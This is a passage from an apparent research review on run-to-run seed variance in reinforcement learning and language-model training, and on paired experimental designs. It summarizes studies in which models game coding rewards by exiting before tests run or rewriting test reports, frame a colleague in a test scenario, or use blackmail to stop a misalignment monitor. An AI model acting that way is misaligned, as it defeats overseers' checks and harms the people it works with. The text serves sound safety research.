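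Scores from different seeds do not always form tight clusters. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) plots the final scores of 50 seeds on a simulated gene-therapy task. One of its learning methods produced a dense group of low scores and a broad spread of higher ones, with 16 of the 50 seeds completing the key step at most 15% of the time. Scores can also vary without clustering. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), agents learned to reach assigned squares on an 8 × 8 grid. Their success in the final evaluation ranged from about 26% to 67% across seeds, with no obvious gap, despite similar training statistics. This is variation in capability rather than choice of goal, because the agents differed in how reliably they reached an assigned square.

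### Outcomes too rare for a small batch

After noticing odd agents in their plots, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three color channels, which gives an agent more ways to learn the task. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair, and searched the results for outliers.

Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 agents to strongly prefer a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. One would expect this from an agent that relied on the blue channel, where a yellow line is invisible, but the paper does not establish how Agent-439 found its goal. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. Two agents did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one.

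One case in 512 runs gives only a rough estimate of how often training produces an agent like Agent-439, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 90. The researchers also searched 22 measurements per agent for unusual agents, and a search that large will nearly always find an agent that is unique on some measurement. Agent-439's preference was measured on 1,000 levels, so the size of the search does not make it a measurement fluke. But a new run is more likely to be unusual in some way than to be unusual in this particular way.

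A smaller batch would probably have missed Agent-439. If an outcome occurs in a share p of runs, the probability of not seeing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing nothing solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If n runs produce zero cases, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is therefore about 3/n. The table uses the exact equation, which gives lower values than 3/n when n is small.

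| Number of runs | Highest rate compatible with zero cases | Chance of seeing a 1-in-512 outcome at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 1% |
| 10 | 26% | 2% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 18% |
| 512 | 0.6% | 63% |
| 1,533 | 0.2% | 95% |

If ten CoinRun agents all ran past the moved coin, a quarter of all runs might still learn to pursue it. To have a 95% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs in 1 of 512 runs, a lab needs about 1,530 runs. Those would take roughly 1,000 GPU hours in the small maze and 61,000 in the original, or seven years on one GPU.

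The same limit applies after researchers correct the reward. If ten runs with the corrected reward show no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%. Showing that it is lower than the rate under the flawed reward requires a separate calculation. The bound also holds only if the researchers would recognize the failure if it occurred. Agent-439's unusual preference appeared in a test that paired a white gem with a yellow line, and more training runs would not have revealed it without a test of that kind.

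A rare outcome can also be a good one. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) describes 48 models fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical. One formed a cluster of its own and beat all the others on out-of-distribution sentences. A random sample of ten of the 48 would have had only a 21% chance of including it.

### How far the maze results carry

Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that the small toy maze may be too uniform for agents to learn meaningful generalizations. They expect agents in richer visual settings to develop real preferences between colour and shape, even though the maze agents did not. Real photographs also seldom contain the pure colours that separate one channel from another. The maze results show that the seed can change which object a capable agent pursues, but the 50–50 splits and 1-in-512 outlier are not estimates for larger systems.

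The seed also controlled both the network's initial weights and the mazes the agent trained on, so the experiment cannot separate their effects on the agent's preference. A lab that retrains from fixed starting weights on a fixed set of mazes might see less variation. Some might remain, since the order of the examples was enough to make Tartaglini and colleagues' models differ.

Later work suggests one way that clusters could arise in reinforcement learning. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained agents, using 25 seeds, to find a piece of cheese on an open grid. In some levels the cheese was always in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. Over many runs, the policies fell into a few classes:

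- moving at random
- moving up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was
- taking a shortest path to the corner
- taking a shortest path to the corner that passed through the cheese if possible
- going straight to the cheese

An agent's behaviour could stay in one class for a long time and then change quickly to another, and not every run went through every class. If the timing of these changes varies with the seed, runs of the same length will end in different classes, with some agents heading for the corner, others for the cheese, and few in between. Longer training might then lead the agents to behave alike, which would not happen if each had settled permanently on its own goal.

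*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also repeats its experiments over several seeds, but it mainly reports averages with standard errors, which do not show whether the runs cluster. The design of one task fits the colour-channel account. The cheese sits on a dish during training and apart from it in the test. The researchers gave the agent six identical input channels showing the dish and one showing the cheese, because the repetition encourages the agent to pursue the dish. How the input encodes an object can influence which goal the agent learns, even when the reward stays the same.

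In a later study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in 8 × 8 mazes. They trained some agents on one goal and others on two goals in succession, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues saw. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, so agents that share a first stage may also share a bias that reseeding only the second stage would not reveal.

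Brown and Young predicted much of the behaviour of their 298 agents from the agents' training histories, using a single model with 57 fitted parameters. This suggests that the choice of goal is far from random in their mazes. But they trained each agent with only one seed, which they list as a limitation. They argue that the symmetries among their many training sequences play a similar role to repeated seeds. These symmetries help support conclusions about averages, such as the stronger influence of shape, but they don't show how much two agents with the same training history would differ. A comparison between two rewards has to distinguish the effect of the reward from that variation.

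## How much reward hacking and misalignment vary between language-model runs

Runs of a language-model experiment usually share a pretrained starting point, so they might vary less than the maze agents did. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which models learn to cheat on programming tasks. Researchers measure how often the models cheat and how they behave in situations unrelated to programming. They use the second measurement to check for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour leads to much broader bad behaviour.

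MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reported such a case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Models that learned reward hacking in the company's own coding environments then misbehaved in unrelated tests. Outsiders had neither the environments nor the model's weights, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

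### Two seeds in an exploitable coding environment

The models wrote programs for competition problems, and most of the reward depended on passing the tests. Golechha and colleagues left three loopholes open. A program could exit with a success code before any test ran, return an object that counts as equal to everything, or change the test report to "passed".

The researchers gave the models information about the loopholes in two ways. In the prompted setting, they described the loopholes in the instructions and asked the model not to use them. In the document setting, they left the loopholes out of the instructions but first trained the model on about 70,000 synthetic texts, such as invented news articles and blog posts, that described them. A configuration error also produced a combined setting, in which the models got both the documents and the hints in the instructions.

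The comparison arm used the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes disabled. This is close to retraining with a corrected reward, since cheating no longer earns any reward.

One of the misalignment tests gives the model a chance to frame a colleague. In the version that *Shallow Beliefs* describes, the model works as a trading assistant and learns from emails that the firm will expand its AI trading programme if one more human manager turns out to have broken the rules. The model can invent a violation. In another test, the model can use blackmail to stop the firm from installing a system that would detect misaligned thinking. The results for the Olmo 3 models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters, were as follows:

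| Model and setting | Seed | Frames a colleague | Disrupts the monitor | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-7B, documents | 1 | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo-7B, documents | 2 | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo-7B, documents and hints | 1 | 44% | 2% | 10.1% |
| Olmo-7B, documents and hints | 2 | 71% | 3% | 14.8% |
| Olmo-32B, documents | 1 | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo-32B, documents | 2 | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

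The framing rates of the two Olmo-7B runs differ by 26 percentage points in one setting and 27 in the other. All the framing rates are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 transcripts per model. If so, the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 7 points, so noise in the test does not explain these gaps, though it could explain the 10-point gap between the two Olmo-32B runs.

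With two runs, the estimate of the run-to-run standard deviation σ is their difference divided by √2. For Olmo-7B, two pairs of runs give estimates of 18 and 19 points, close to the 17 points for Feng and colleagues' acknowledgement rates. But two pairs are too few to estimate σ precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 points to more than 50, the largest standard deviation a percentage can have.

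Suppose a lab wants to know how adding the hints affects Olmo-7B. If it trains only with seed 1, the framing rate falls from 65% to 44%, and the hints seem to help. With seed 2, the rate rises from 39% to 71%, and the hints seem to do serious harm. The average over both seeds is an increase of 5.5 points, but two runs per setting are too few to distinguish that from zero. The hints are part of the prompt, not the reward, but seed variance could mislead a comparison of two rewards in the same way.

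Some of the spread may be due to when the researchers tested each run. For nearly every run, they hand-picked a checkpoint from just after reward hacking peaked. As with the cheese-seeking agents, longer training might have made the runs more alike.

In the document setting, the Olmo-7B comparison arm also drifted slightly towards misalignment, even though the loopholes were disabled. The seed 1 run was among the most misaligned in the project, but this drift made its increase over the comparison arm less clearly significant. Anyone who had compared that run only with the model before reinforcement learning would have attributed all of the change to reward hacking. The drift is also a reason to repeat the comparison arm, since a single comparison run can be as unusual as a single reward-hacking run.

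In the prompted setting, the researchers tried three strengths of the penalty for moving away from the original model, but the comparison arm used only the strongest. Runs with a weaker penalty therefore differ from the comparison arm in two ways.

Golechha and colleagues report consistent reward hacking but inconsistent emergent misalignment. We would expect this from underspecification, because cheating directly raises the reward, while whether the model would frame a colleague does not affect it.

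### When hacking takes over

Runs that all learn to hack may still do so at different times. For *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, trained on LeetCode programming problems. The runs cover 33 recipes, each of which fixes the starting model, the problems and their order, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem.

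In most of the runs, the prompt named a function, run_tests, that would check the solution, but did not show its code. A model could earn full reward by writing its own, easier version of the function. In the other runs, the prompt included a few example tests, and a model could earn full reward by hardcoding their answers.

Let Hₜ be the share of attempts at training step t that are hacks. Deng and colleagues define the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which this share is at least one half:

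t₅₀ = min { t : Hₜ ≥ 0.5 }

A run that never gets there receives the final step as its onset.

For eight recipes, the researchers trained the larger model ten times each. They split the ten runs at random into two groups of five, used the median onset of one group to predict the median onset of the other, and averaged the error over 100 such splits. The prediction was off by 23.5% on average, and by 0 to 44.5% for individual recipes. The recipe with the lowest learning rate had zero error, probably because its runs did not reach the threshold and were all assigned the final step as their onset.

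Part of the 23.5% comes from noise in the second group. If the two groups' errors are independent and equally large, the median of five runs differs from a recipe's true median by about 23.5%/√2, or 17%.

The same figure roughly indicates how much single runs vary. If onset times follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the median of five runs has a standard error of about 0.54σ, and two such medians differ by about 0.60σ on average. A difference of 23.5% then implies that σ is about 39% of the typical onset time. With a typical onset at step 200, roughly a third of runs would begin hacking before step 120 or after step 280. These runs all shared the same order of problems, which is part of the recipe, so runs that also reshuffle the problems might vary more.

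In this example, if a lab stopped every run at step 200, only half of the runs would be mostly hacking. At step 360, nearly all of them would be hacking. In a short experiment, a corrected reward that only delayed hacking could therefore appear to prevent it.

Deng and colleagues wanted to predict the onset without training the larger model. Their simulator tracks the probability that the model solves, hacks or fails each problem, and how the attempts at one step change these probabilities for all the problems. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, which together took fewer resources than three runs of the larger one. Its prediction of the larger model's median onset was off by 11.3%.

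The simulator also ranked the eight recipes better than five real runs of each did, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67. So even five runs per recipe did not reliably show which recipes hack sooner. A developer who wants to stop training before hacking starts would care more about the runs in which it starts early, and the simulator was only slightly better at predicting these. Its loss for the 20th percentile of onset times was 0.079, compared with 0.083 for the real runs. The simulator's predictions were for changes in model size, problem order, learning rate and number of attempts, so they do not show that it could predict the effect of correcting a reward.

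### Twelve models after insecure code

Emergent misalignment first became known in models trained to write insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how reliably it appears by fine-tuning 12 open models, nearly all with two seeds. They trained one copy of each model to imitate insecure code and another to imitate secure code. The comparison varies the training data and uses no reward, but it is still useful here because it measures how often repeated training on the same narrow fault leads to broader misalignment.

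The researchers gave each trained model 240 unfinished sentences, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would", and collected three completions of each. Another language model scored them from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned. For each seed, the effect of the insecure code is the average score from one run trained on secure code minus the average score from one run trained on insecure code.

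Two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed a statistically significant effect on both seeds, and three others showed it on only one. Schreiber and Goldstein list the remaining seven as showing no effect in their main table but count six in their text. The full results in the appendix explain the difference. Six models had no significant increase in misalignment on either seed, while the seventh, Llama-3.1-8B, has no data for the second seed and so should count as one null result rather than two.

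The three models with a significant effect on only one seed don't clearly show that chance decides whether emergent misalignment appears. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the effect was 1.34 points on the first seed (p = 0.205) and 2.29 on the second (p = 0.010). These p-values imply standard errors of about 1.06 and 0.89, so the gap of 0.95 between the seeds has a standard error of 1.38. The two results are therefore compatible with the same underlying effect, even though only the second is significant. For Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-Base, the gaps are about 1.5 and 1.8 standard errors, respectively, if the test was about equally noisy for both seeds, which is suggestive at best.

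Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Schreiber and Goldstein count among the models without an effect, is a better case for real variation between seeds. Insecure code made it 0.33 points less aligned on one seed and 0.37 points more aligned on the other. The increase is significant on its own (p = 0.038), although insecure code was expected to reduce alignment. The gap between the two seeds is 2.8 standard errors. Noise in the test alone would produce a gap that large in about one in 200 comparisons, and only eleven models had two seeds to compare.

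Together, the eleven pairs give a standard deviation of about 0.53 points for the effect measured on one seed, including noise in the test. The average effect was about twice this standard deviation for Qwen3-235B and seven times for DeepSeek-V3.1. Repeating the experiment on DeepSeek-V3.1 would probably show the effect again. For most of the other models, the result from a single seed is weak evidence about the effect.

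The timing also varied. The researchers looked for the latest checkpoint at which the insecure-code model was not yet significantly less aligned than the secure-code one. For DeepSeek-V3.1, this was step 8 of 40 on both seeds. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 on one seed, when the model had learned 97% of the insecure coding skill, and step 12 on the other, when it had learned 75%.

### Effects that show up in a few runs

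Not every comparison needs dozens of runs. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) added a strong penalty for cheating to a coding reward, which reduced cheating from more than 80% of passing solutions to less than 5%, on average over 8 to 16 seeds. In *Shallow Beliefs*, the models that learned to hack did so in nearly every attempt by the end of training. The same paper compared models trained with and without documents that excuse reward hacking, and the two groups' misalignment scores did not overlap, even with only four or five runs per group.

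Smaller effects can also be stable. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), researchers trained models of two sizes on programming problems, using three rules for which tests to keep and three seeds for each rule. Stricter filtering led to more programs that exceeded their resource limits, at both sizes and consistently across seeds. The larger model solved almost the same share of problems whether the researchers kept all the tests or only a strict selection, and the standard deviation of that share across seeds was at most half a point.

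What matters is the size of the effect Δ relative to σ. If scores follow a bell curve, a single run from each arm shows the effect in the right direction with probability

Φ( Δ / (σ√2) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. With σ at 20 points, roughly the figure for the framing test, an effect of 80 points comes out in the right direction 99.8% of the time. An effect of 10 points comes out in the wrong direction 36% of the time. But a lab with one run per arm cannot estimate σ, and a gap of 80 points could also mean that it happened to get one each of two very different kinds of model.

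Whether the reward directly scores a behaviour may help predict how much that behaviour varies between runs. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) compared two rewards, with three seeds each, in an experiment on reasoning rather than reward hacking. A model read part of a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. One reward depended only on whether the decision was correct. The other added a bonus when the decision depended on the model's written reasoning.

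To measure this dependence, Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning off halfway, or replaced it with neutral filler, and counted how often the decision changed. If the content of the reasoning matters, filler should change more decisions than the cut does. The "dependence gap" is the difference between the two rates:

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
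| Correct decisions plus bonus for dependence | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

Each of these gaps is statistically significant when individual decisions are the unit of analysis, so two of the runs under the first reward have significant gaps in opposite directions. The average gap is 0.056 higher with the bonus, which is about one standard error when each run counts as one observation. Of the nine possible pairs with one run from each arm, six favour the bonus, two favour the simpler reward and one is a tie.

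The runs with a bonus for dependence varied much less than the runs without one. This fits the contrast between consistent hacking and inconsistent misalignment in Golechha and colleagues' experiment, although three runs per reward are too few to establish a difference in spread. If the pattern is general, a few runs may be enough to show that correcting a reward stops the hacking, but many more would be needed to show how the correction changes the side effects.

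### Seeds or set-up

Some models trained to reward hack show little emergent misalignment. In June 2026, researchers reported training two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, on a varied collection of exploitable programming tasks, using reinforcement learning alone and no synthetic documents about the loopholes. Both models learned to reward hack frequently, and the hacking carried over to some new environments. GPT-OSS-120B often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before hacking. But both models' scores on MacDiarmid and colleagues' misalignment tests stayed close to zero, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed the monitor test, as it had before training.

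The researchers list too few seeds as one possible explanation for finding no misalignment. If each model counts as one run and the two models are interchangeable, finding no misalignment in two runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 78%, by the formula used for rare maze agents. The null result alone therefore does not rule out that reward hacking often leads to misalignment.

The pattern across models makes chance a less plausible explanation. The two projects share one model, GPT-OSS-120B, and their results for it roughly agree. In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, it showed at most a minimal increase in misalignment in the prompted setting and a decrease in the combined one. The high framing rates come from Olmo-7B, and all four of its runs with synthetic documents were at 39% or above. Seeds can plausibly account for the difference between 39% and 71%, but they are a poor explanation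 for the difference between those runs and a model that stays near zero.

Models may differ in how often they reward hack for reasons other than their companies' training methods. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports results for several Qwen models that were given the same training and then tested on a different set of programming problems. The rate of reward hacking rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after an initial stage of fine-tuning on examples and 17% after reinforcement learning. This is evidence that the starting model matters, though some of the gap could be chance if each figure comes from a single run.

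How a model learns about the loopholes also seems to matter. Neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack in the document setting, but all four models did in the combined setting. With hints alone, the most misaligned Olmo-7B runs framed a colleague 18% of the time, well below the rate in any run that had seen the documents. But the hints-only runs also started from a different version of Olmo-7B, so the documents may not fully explain the difference.

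The effects of other differences are harder to separate. The June experiment required a wide range of hacks, whereas Golechha and colleagues' models could memorize three. Varied hacks could produce more misalignment by teaching a general habit of seeking reward. They could equally produce less, if they teach only a collection of separate tricks while a single repeated hack teaches the model that it is the sort of model that cheats. The strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model may also matter. With a strong penalty, Golechha and colleagues saw less misalignment, along with reasoning that left out the hack. They do not claim that the penalty causes the misleading reasoning, because they have not tried enough seeds.

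Seed variance is a much more plausible explanation for a disagreement about inoculation prompts, which are training instructions that present reward hacking as acceptable in the hope that learning to hack will not lead the model to misbehave more generally. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo-7B once with each of six variants of the instructions, and saw the most misalignment on the framing and monitor tests with inoculation prompts. *Shallow Beliefs* used five runs per condition on Llama-3.3-70B and found that inoculation reduced misalignment to about the level of models that never learned to hack. The models and environments differ, so the prompts may work in one case and not in the other. But if framing rates vary between runs by close to 19 points, one run per variant could rank the six in almost any order.

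## Where the randomness comes from and what pairing removes

When framing rates vary by 19 points between runs, a lab can estimate a reward's effect more precisely by training more runs. It can also pair the runs, giving both runs in a pair the same starting point and seed, so that some of the chance variation cancels when the lab subtracts one score from the other. How much cancels depends first of all on what the seed controls.

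### From the pretraining seed to the graphics processor

Chance enters training at several points. The table lists them roughly in the order in which they occur.

| Source | What it decides | How to match it in a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed | The initial weights and data order of the base model | Start both runs from the same base model |
| Initial weights | The starting point of a new network, or of layers added for fine-tuning | Use the same seed, or copy the weights |
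| Data order | When the model sees each problem, level or example | Use the same seed |
| Sampled attempts | Which actions or words the policy tries during reinforcement learning | Use the same seed, which works only while the two policies agree |
| Hardware nondeterminism | How the arithmetic rounds | Switch it off where the software allows |

Hardware nondeterminism arises because a graphics processor splits a long sum into parts and may add them in a different order each time. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order can change the result. If a computer keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

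Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that this changed the output of one operation by 0.003%. No seed controls it, but in the software library they tested, a lab can switch it off, which makes the operations about 15% slower. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, also got different results with different graphics processor models and training software versions. They could not make image segmentation, one of their five tasks, exactly repeatable.

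One might expect the initial weights to matter far more than rounding. To find out, Summers and Dinneen trained 100 copies of a small image-recognition network on CIFAR-10 for each source of randomness, varying only that source:

| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy | Test images on which two copies disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 points | 10.6% |
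| Random cropping and flipping of pictures | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| Rounding on the graphics processor | 0.22 points | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 points | 10.7% |

If the four sources contributed separately, their variances would add, giving a standard deviation of about 0.47 points. The measured standard deviation was 0.26, hardly more than for rounding alone. Any one source seems enough to produce nearly the full spread. For this network, matching the initial weights and the data order would reduce the spread very little if the rounding still differed.

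Bouthillier and colleagues also varied the sources of randomness one at a time, with 200 runs for each. The choice of examples for the training and test sets caused the most variance. Initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as data order. The search for good hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate, added about as much variance as the initial weights. A lab that tunes the learning rate again after correcting the reward therefore adds another source of randomness to its comparison.

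### How a change in one weight grows

Summers and Dinneen then looked for the smallest change that would produce the same spread. They trained a network twice with every source of randomness matched, but in the second run they changed one weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The accuracies of the two runs differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 points after two, and 10.42 points after three.

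Both runs reached an accuracy of about 90% but produced different networks. When the researchers repeated the experiment 100 times, changing one randomly chosen weight each time, pairs of the resulting networks disagreed on an average of 10.6% of the test images. Varying every source of randomness led to almost exactly the same rate of disagreement.

The difference can grow because slightly different weights give slightly different gradients, which can push the weights further apart at the next update. Linear models were an exception. Their loss has no separate local minima, and a run with one changed weight stayed close to the original throughout training and made the same predictions. The runs diverged when the researchers added a single hidden layer.

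Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured when in training a network is most sensitive. They trained a network up to some step, copied it, disturbed the weights of one copy, and then trained both copies with identical data order and other random choices. To see whether the copies had ended in the same basin, they measured the loss along the straight line between the two final sets of weights, θ and θ′:

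barrier = the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)

Here L is the training loss. A barrier of zero means no region of higher loss separates the two solutions. On CIFAR-10, disturbing a single weight at the start of training reliably produced a large barrier, but the same disturbance had much less effect only 0.5% of the way through. Halfway through, it took a disturbance about a tenth the size of the initial weights to produce any barrier.

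Two networks can also have different weights because the same neurons sit in a different order. Kwok and colleagues rearranged the neurons of one copy to match the other, but this did not lower the barrier, so the copies had probably learned different functions. Despite the paper's title, the gap between the copies did not grow exponentially, unlike the gap in a textbook chaotic system.

Summers and Dinneen's results appear to conflict with this. They trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes, introduced randomness only after that, and still got nearly the full spread in accuracy. The two papers use different measures and also disturb training differently. Kwok and colleagues changed the weights slightly, once, whereas Summers and Dinneen let the random choices differ at every step after the 50th pass. A changed reward is more like the second case, since it can keep pushing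 the two runs apart for the rest of training.

Runs that start from a pretrained model are usually much more stable, but Kwok and colleagues found that more pretraining did not always help language models. On two sentence-pair tasks, BERT had the largest barriers when fine-tuning started from the final pretrained checkpoint. Longer pretraining could also make OLMo, a larger model, less stable when fine-tuned on mathematics problems. A lab therefore cannot assume that two runs will stay similar just because their base model was heavily pretrained.

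### What cancels when two runs share a seed

Suppose a lab trains n pairs, each with its own seed sᵢ, and takes the difference within each pair:

Dᵢ = Y(flawed, sᵢ) − Y(intended, sᵢ)

If the runs share a seed, their scores may rise and fall together, and the variance of the difference is no longer simply 2σ². The covariance comes in as a third term:

Var(Dᵢ) = σ² + σ² − 2 Cov(Y(flawed, s), Y(intended, s))

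The covariance equals ρσ², where ρ is the seed-level correlation. It is positive if seeds that give a high score under one reward tend to give a high score under the other. Averaging n pairs divides the variance by n, so

Var(average of the Dᵢ) = 2σ²(1 − ρ) / n

With independent runs, the average difference has the same expected value and a variance of 2σ²/n, so pairing affects only the precision. The table shows the size of this effect for a run-to-run standard deviation of 20 points.

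| Seed-level correlation ρ | Standard deviation of one difference | Independent runs that one paired run replaces |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 34.6 points | 0.67 |
| 0 | 28.3 points | 1 |
| 0.5 | 20.0 points | 2 |
| 0.9 | 8.9 points | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.8 points | 100 |

Moderate correlations help only moderately, and a negative one makes pairing worse than useless.

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing whenever possible. To compare two algorithms with ten runs each, they would make ten random splits of the data and train both algorithms on each split. They would treat the other sources of randomness the same way, using new seeds for each pair but the same seeds for both runs in a pair.

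Their appendix overstates the benefit of pairing, though. It gives the standard deviation of the difference between unpaired runs as σ_A + σ_B. When runs are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation is √(σ_A² + σ_B²), the formula the paper uses in its main text. If both algorithms have a standard deviation of 20 points, the appendix's formula gives 40 points, but the correct figure is about 28. It would be 40 only if ρ were −1, meaning that every seed that put one algorithm above its average put the other equally far below its own.

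The highest correlations come from Sharma, who used a simulated economy with 100 households and a government that learns its tax policy. Sharma trained the government with and without the option of paying everyone a basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both versions. The seed-level correlation ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the government's objective and the outcome measured. By the formula above, the 44 paired runs were equivalent to about 140 independent runs at the lowest correlation and several thousand at the highest.

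In one comparison, basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by an estimated 0.039. With pairing, the 95% confidence interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027. Without pairing, the same runs gave an interval of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

Sharma suggests that the government always settles into one of a few fiscal regimes, that the seed largely determines which one, and that basic income only makes adjustments within that regime. In support of this, the typical difference in average GDP between the two versions of one seed was generally less than 15% of the variation across seeds. For wealth inequality, the difference was 50 to 70% of that variation.

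Pairing would work as well for a maze agent as it did in Sharma if the seed decided which colour channel the agent used and correcting the reward didn't affect that choice. But Sharma kept the government's objective the same and gave it an extra policy to use, whereas correcting a reward changes the objective and so could change which solution a seed leads to.

Even when identical runs with the same seed match exactly, the effect of a change in training can still vary from seed to seed. In *When +1% Is Not Enough*, Du (2025) trained a baseline and a variant with each of three seeds on small image and text tasks, then analysed the three differences. When the variant was identical to the baseline, the two runs gave exactly the same accuracy for every seed on Du's single graphics processor. When Du made a small change to the training labels of the CIFAR-10 image task, accuracy rose by 1.82 points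 on average, but the confidence interval for the gain ran from 0.37 to 2.62 points.

Pairing also gains little when the scores in one arm hardly vary. With unequal standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀, the variance of a difference is

Var(D) = σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀

Suppose a behaviour has a standard deviation of 20 points under the flawed reward but only 4 under the intended one. Even with ρ = 0.9, pairing lowers the variance of the difference from 416 to 272, a reduction of 35%. If the standard deviations were equal, the reduction would be 90%. If the correction removed the behaviour from every run, the standard deviation under the intended reward would be zero and pairing would not reduce the variance at all.

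Pairing has a similar limit when the outcome is yes or no. If 60% of runs fail under the flawed reward and 30% under the intended one, pairing helps most when every seed that fails under the intended reward also fails under the flawed one. The difference is then 1 for 30% of seeds and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. With independent runs, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.45. Pairing can therefore save at most about half the runs in this example.

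### Shared seeds and shared base models

For language models, sharing a seed is very different from sharing a base model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals in 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. An earlier project had pretrained three base models on each of 25 datasets, with only the seed differing among the three. Chang and colleagues gave every base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time.

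They then collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 harmful prompts, and used another language model to judge which responses were refusals. This gave each model a refusal profile, a list of how often it failed to refuse each prompt. The researchers correlated the profiles of pairs of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 responses per prompt:

| What the two models share | Correlation between refusal profiles |
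|---|---|
| The base model | 0.984 |
| The pretraining data and seed, but not the pretraining run | 0.844 |
| The pretraining data only | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the seed | 0.779 |

Chang and colleagues got the figure of 0.844 by pretraining one of the base models twice more from its original seed. On the same dataset, the correlation was 0.985 for models that shared a base model and 0.814 for models with different pretraining seeds. Repeating the seed therefore raised the correlation by only about 18% as much as sharing the base model did. On harmless prompts, repeating the seed did not raise the correlation, which averaged 0.819 for the same seed and 0.851 for different seeds. Sharing only the initial weights, or only the data order, made no detectable difference to the refusal of harmful prompts.

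This happens because small differences in the weights grow during training. In a short test, Chang and colleagues started three runs from identical weights, with the same seed and code, on the same type of processor. After one step, at least 93 of the 99 blocks of weights differed between any two runs. The distance between the runs was about 2.5 millionths of the size of the weights, but by step 100 it was about 2%. In one of the full reruns, the distance from the original was already 86% of the final distance between models with different seeds at step 2,500 of 69,369, and it was 94% at the end.

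These correlations are computed across prompts and show whether two models fail on the same ones, whereas the ρ in the pairing formula is computed across seeds and shows whether a seed that scores high in one arm also scores high in the other. Two models could have perfectly correlated profiles even if one refused every prompt 10 points less often. Models that share neither data nor seed still correlate at 0.779 across prompts, largely because some prompts are easier for almost any model to refuse, but pairing such models at random would give a ρ of zero.

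In the same experiment, Chang and colleagues also broke down the variance between models in their average failure to refuse, which is closer to the quantity the formula uses. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of this variance, the base model for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. The estimates are rough, with 95% intervals of 16 to 59% for the base model and 11 to 37% for the post-training seed.

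If the total variance is 100 units, the base model accounts for 32 and the post-training seed for 19. When a lab compares two rewards using models pretrained on the same data, the data contribute nothing to the difference. If each arm has its own base model and post-training seed, each score has a variance of 32 + 19 = 51 units, and the difference between the two scores has a variance of 102. If both arms start from the same base model and the effects are additive, the base model's contribution cancels, leaving a variance of 2 × 19 = 38 units.

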